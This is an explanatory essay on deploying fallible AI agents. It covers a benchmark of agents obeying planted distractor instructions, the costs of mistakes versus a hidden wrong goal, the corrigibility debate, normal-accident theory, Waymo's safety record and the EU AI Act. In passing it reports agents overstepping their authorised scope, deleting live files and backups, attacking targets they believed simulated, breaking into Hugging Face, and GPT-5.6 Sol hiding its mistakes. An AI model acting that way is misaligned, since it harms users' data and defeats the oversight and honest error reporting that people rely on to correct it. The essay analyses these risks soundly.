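Across all ten models, the rank correlation between tasks solved and task alignment is about −0.06, practically zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally capable, but GPT-5.5 obeyed 73% of the distractors it saw and Claude obeyed 6%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many of the original tasks as the small GPT-5.4 nano but resisted distractors slightly less often. Differences in training probably matter more here than capability, although a test of ten models at one moment cannot show how the problem will change.

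Mavali and colleagues measured cue use only on tasks that an agent could already solve, so weaker agents faced an easier set. The gap between Qwen's 72% and GPT-5.5's 85% is therefore smaller than it would be on the same tasks. They did not filter tasks this way for distraction resistance, which accounts for most of the differences in the table.

The benchmark sorts failures by what the agent did, which does not show why it did it. An agent that creates the marker file may believe that its user wants every instruction in the project followed, which would be an honest mistake. The most common failure was to obey both instructions, so the agents were usually still doing what the user had asked. The researchers tried six general defences against stray instructions, but these mostly made agents ignore the cues as well, so the agents failed more of their tasks.

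Each agent attempted each task three times, and GPT-5.5's distraction resistance hardly changed between sets of runs. An overall rate like this does not show whether the model obeys the same distractors every time, but comparing the three results for each task would help settle that. If it does obey the same ones, developers can look for what they have in common.

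## Whether to deploy a system that will still make mistakes

No test or proof will show that an agent has stopped failing, so anyone who wants to use one has to decide which failures to accept. A company that knows its agent makes mistakes can estimate the damage and limit it. A wrong goal is harder to plan for because it may become apparent only when those limits are weakest.

### What each kind of failure costs

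Suppose a company gives its agent a million tasks a year. The agent makes a mistake in one task in 10,000, and each mistake costs \$500 to fix. The company can expect 100 mistakes a year, at a total cost of \$50,000. If the mistakes are independent, about 95% of years will have between 80 and 120 of them, so the company can budget for them.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden wrong goal that would cost \$100 million. The expected cost is \$1 million, 20 times the cost of the mistakes, but the actual cost will be either nothing or \$100 million, which may be more than the company owns. A company with \$20 million in assets can lose only \$20 million, so its own expected cost is \$200,000. Other people bear the remaining \$800,000.

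These figures are invented, and in practice the 1% would be the hardest to estimate. But the expected loss from the wrong goal is still larger unless its probability is below one in 2,000.

More routine testing mainly lowers the \$50,000. The table's figures for testing and experiments assume that the testers find no wrong goal, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that one is still there.

| Measure | Expected cost of mistakes | Expected cost of a hidden wrong goal |
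|---|---|---|
| None | \$50,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| Routine testing that halves the mistakes and would reveal a wrong goal 10% of the time | \$25,000 | \$901,000 |
| Experiments that would reveal a wrong goal 90% of the time | \$50,000 | \$101,000 |
| Backups and limited permissions that cut every loss by 90% | \$5,000 | \$100,000, if the limits hold |

Backups and limited permissions work well against mistakes because a mistaken agent has no reason to get around them. The agent that emptied 614 junctions could not have deleted the live files if its account had lacked permission to change them. A backup helps only if it is out of the agent's reach, and at PocketOS the agent's access key also let it delete the backups. Review works in a similar way, because an agent that honestly proposes the wrong deletion will show the reviewer the list of files.

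An agent with a wrong goal may have a reason to get around the limits. If it has an even chance of succeeding, the expected cost in the last row rises from \$100,000 to \$550,000. Training and review also correct only the behaviour that people see, so a wrong goal that survives them is likely to appear when nobody is checking, when the agent has unusually wide permissions, or when the stakes are too high for a realistic rehearsal.

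Some wrong goals are easy to notice. A coding agent that gives too much weight to finishing its tasks may exceed its authority often enough for its developer to count the cases and estimate the harm. Some honest mistakes do enormous damage. When a million tasks run on copies of the same model, one false belief could cause the same damage many times before anyone notices.

### Why a well-meaning system may be easier to correct

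Christiano has argued that a well-meaning system's errors matter less because the system will help people fix them. In *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), he calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps its operators find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. An agent that acts on its operators' current preferences should be corrigible as long as they want it to be. For example, when someone presses the off button, it turns off because the person wants it to.

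The agent doesn't need to be right about everything its operators want. It may be wrong about which files a user wants to keep and still correctly predict that the user doesn't want it to lie. If it is considering an action because the action would mislead the user, the user's objection should be especially easy to predict.

Christiano expects the errors of such a system to shrink over time. An agent that knows it has only a rough idea of its operators' preferences also knows that they would like it to have a better one. If it helps build a successor, it will try to give the successor the operators' preferences instead of its own. Christiano compares this to walking in a ravine instead of on a balance beam, because a small step to the side does no harm. Developers would need to get close enough to the right goal without having to specify human values exactly.

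An agent that cooperates only as a means to some other goal leaves much less room for error. Even a slight difference between its goal and its operators' could turn it against them, because letting them correct it would make its goal harder to achieve. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goal. The paper proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the AI accepts such changes, and claims this does not reduce performance.

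Good intentions do not guarantee corrigibility either. In a discussion with the researcher Wei Dai, Christiano described an AI that effectively pursues his long-term values but would probably take power from him in the short term, so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. He would call it aligned but not corrigible. A company that relies on his argument therefore needs evidence that its agent both means well and accepts correction.

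Christiano admits that the argument is informal and that a learned willingness to accept correction could break down in unfamiliar situations. A correction can also wear off quickly. When Mythos 5 was reminded of its limits, the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, worries that an AI that accepts correction while it is less intelligent than people might behave very differently once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of accepting correction. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so it would not be a principle the AI reconsiders. Another critic accepts that a corrigible system would repair most of its own defects but thinks it would probably, eventually, develop one that it does not repair. For example, it might come to care about its operator's close friends for their own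 sake.

### Well-intentioned catastrophes

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that good intentions guarantee too little, because an agent trying to help its user could still carry out a sophisticated plan that turns out to be catastrophic for that user. In her example, an AI concludes that it is in a simulation run by another AI. It then takes an irreversible step that its real user would forbid, because it expects the user in the simulated world to approve.

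A defender of Christiano's definition replied that this was possible in theory but would be surprising, especially in a system that developers had trained to be corrigible. The defender argued that if the AI could predict that its user would say no, it could hardly be trying to do what the user wants. Kosoy answered that the defender had conceded her point by making corrigibility a condition in addition to good intentions. She added that the AI might not predict the refusal, because its false belief about the simulation would also affect what it expected the user to say.

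Her example sounds less far-fetched after the attacks by Mythos 5, which believed its targets were simulated and so had little reason to ask for permission. The attacks are not a clear case of a well-meaning mistake, but they show that a false belief can leave an agent too confident to check whether the belief is true.

Wei Dai raised the separate problem that some errors about values are hard to call honest. For example, an AI might fail to work out that its user would object to simulations so detailed that the simulated minds suffer, and so run them. Christiano would count this as a moral error by an aligned system. Wei Dai replied that such errors vary in kind and severity, and that some must be so bad that nobody would say the AI was trying to do what its user wanted, and he asked where the line was.

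Christiano had no formal answer. He replied that nobody will build an AI that knows every relevant fact about human preferences, so any realistic definition of alignment has to allow some errors, and there may be no sharp line between success and failure. But he was confident about some cases, such as an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. It hides the plot because it knows that people would object, so it is not aligned.

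Concealment is therefore useful evidence when the size of an error doesn't show whether it was an honest mistake or the result of a wrong goal. But it doesn't help with an agent that hides nothing and never considers whether its user would object.

Wei Dai also worried that a well-meaning AI could damage the judgement people need to correct it, so that they might no longer see its mistakes. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or offer them something as hard to resist as an addictive game. It might even give them a persuasive moral argument that it sincerely believes but that is wrong.

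### The errors have to be recoverable

The argument from correctability works only if people can still put things right after an error. Suppose an agent has a false belief that costs a company \$500 each time the agent acts on it. If the agent reports the first case, the company loses \$500 instead of the \$20,000 it would lose if it had to discover the pattern itself after 40 cases. But if the first case costs \$100 million, prompt reporting can only prevent further losses.

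One commenter on Christiano's argument argued that a programmer whose AI assistant makes a mess of a web application can usually go back to an earlier version of the code, but a founder who hands the company to a chief executive with very different instincts may not be able to undo the damage. The commenter concluded that corrigibility depends on the AI recognising high-impact actions, so that it checks with someone before taking them. Christiano disagreed. He thought an AI that failed to recognise a morally important decision might do great harm but would still be corrigible.

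Even if the commenter is right about what an agent needs, it may be hard to achieve. As Wei Dai pointed out, whether an action is reversible depends on what people value. Nobody can undo every consequence of an action, so "reversible" has to mean that people can restore what they care about. An agent that wrongly thinks some old results are worthless will also think that deleting them does no lasting harm, so a rule that it must ask before doing anything irreversible won't protect them.

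A company can partly avoid this problem by deciding for itself which actions need approval. For example, it could require a person to approve every permanent deletion, even of files the agent classes as unimportant. This will interrupt a lot of harmless work, but it protects the company even when the agent misjudges what matters.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Whether people can recover from an error also depends on the system around the agent. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone in them is competent and careful. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, which he called *interactive complexity*. The systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to intervene.

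Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The operators made an honest mistake, and the plant's design gave them little chance of noticing it in time.

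An agent is loosely coupled to the rest of the company if it suggests changes to a copy of some code and a person reviews them the next day. It is tightly coupled if it writes to a live database and other programs act on each change within seconds. A mistake that would be trivial in the first case may be irreversible in the second.

Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complex. In a small example of this, Claude deleted a home directory during a test of a safeguard against such deletions.

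Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. From the 1980s they studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which did complex and dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These organisations trained constantly, had people check each other's work and encouraged them to report their own errors. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires central control, that complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, and that an organisation cannot have both. The researchers found that on the carriers, authority moved to the people with the most relevant knowledge when the pace increased, and even junior crew could stop a landing if they saw a danger.

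In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in an organisation that looked highly reliable from outside, some of them caused by safety measures, and concluded that the evidence mostly supported Perrow. The Berkeley group had also chosen organisations with good records, but a few decades without a disaster, like a clean series of tests, are little evidence about disasters that happen once a century.

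A company can still copy some of the carriers' habits, such as letting anyone stop an agent. But checks work less well when copies of one model share blind spots, and error reports are useful only if the agent is honest. An agent like GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes wrote itself instructions to hide its mistakes, would undermine honest error reporting, the habit these organisations most depended on.

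### Waymo's safety record

Companies deploy driverless taxis even though everyone knows they will sometimes fail. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. The table compares their crashes per million miles with Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
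|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with injuries, regardless of fault, compared with an expected 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. About three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58. Because three is such a small count, the true rate of these serious crashes could plausibly be about three times as high, which would still be about 85% below the human rate.

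The results depend on how Waymo estimated the crash rate for human drivers. It used police reports and traffic data from the counties where it operates, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumed that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, and adjusted the human rate to include them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

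The comparison should also use the same unit for Waymo and human drivers. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison. Comparing the number of crashed Waymo vehicles with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are, since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

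The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for measuring how Waymo has changed the roads, but a city choosing between Waymo and professional taxi drivers would want to compare Waymo with the professionals. Waymo says there is no public data for that comparison. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because the average human drives an older car.

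An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the main result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the institute examined 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers. For crashes of all kinds, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one, so a system that does better than human drivers on average can still do worse in a particular place.

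There is still little evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock thought it would take 275 million miles to gather enough, even if nobody died, and Waymo has only now driven about that far. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Before releasing a new version of its software, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a *safety case* rather than this crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The crash figures later help to show whether these decisions were sound.

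This works partly because crashes are easy to notice and most do little harm. Waymo must report any physical contact to the federal government. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Even so, the institute's president, David Harkey, thinks current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. The data on coding agents are far worse, because a user who loses files may never report it and nobody publishes a count of tasks to compare the reports with.

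### What European law accepts

The European Union's AI Act does not require high-risk systems to be free of error. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text of the law as amended in July 2026, the provider of such a system must design it to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and must control those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must test it against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The article does not specify the thresholds. A stricter earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible.

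The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The law lists backups and fail-safe plans among the possible ways to achieve this.

These rules suit mistakes well, because a provider can measure an error rate, publish it and plan for the remaining failures. Article 9 also covers other foreseeable risks, which could include a wrong goal. But a system with a hidden wrong goal may meet the required threshold if the test doesn't reveal the goal. The article is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover a goal the provider could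 not detect.

Neither article applies yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent can delete a company's database, but it does not obviously belong in either group.

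### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published by Reuters that month. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that summer despite knowing it tended to overstep, but it treated a similar fault in GPT-6.1 Astra as a reason not to release that model.

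An agent may leave its authorised scope because it misunderstands the limits or because it gives them too little weight. A developer needs to know which it is to fix the problem, but it can decide against release without knowing. Limits on what an agent may do reduce the damage from its other failures, so if the agent doesn't respect them, that damage is harder to estimate. Delay is also easier to reverse than release. If the tests were too strict, the developer can release the model a few months later, having lost some revenue and perhaps some customers to a competitor. By November, OpenAI had launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

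Shelving a release protects only the members of the public who would have used the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a developer also has to decide which permissions a model should have before release.
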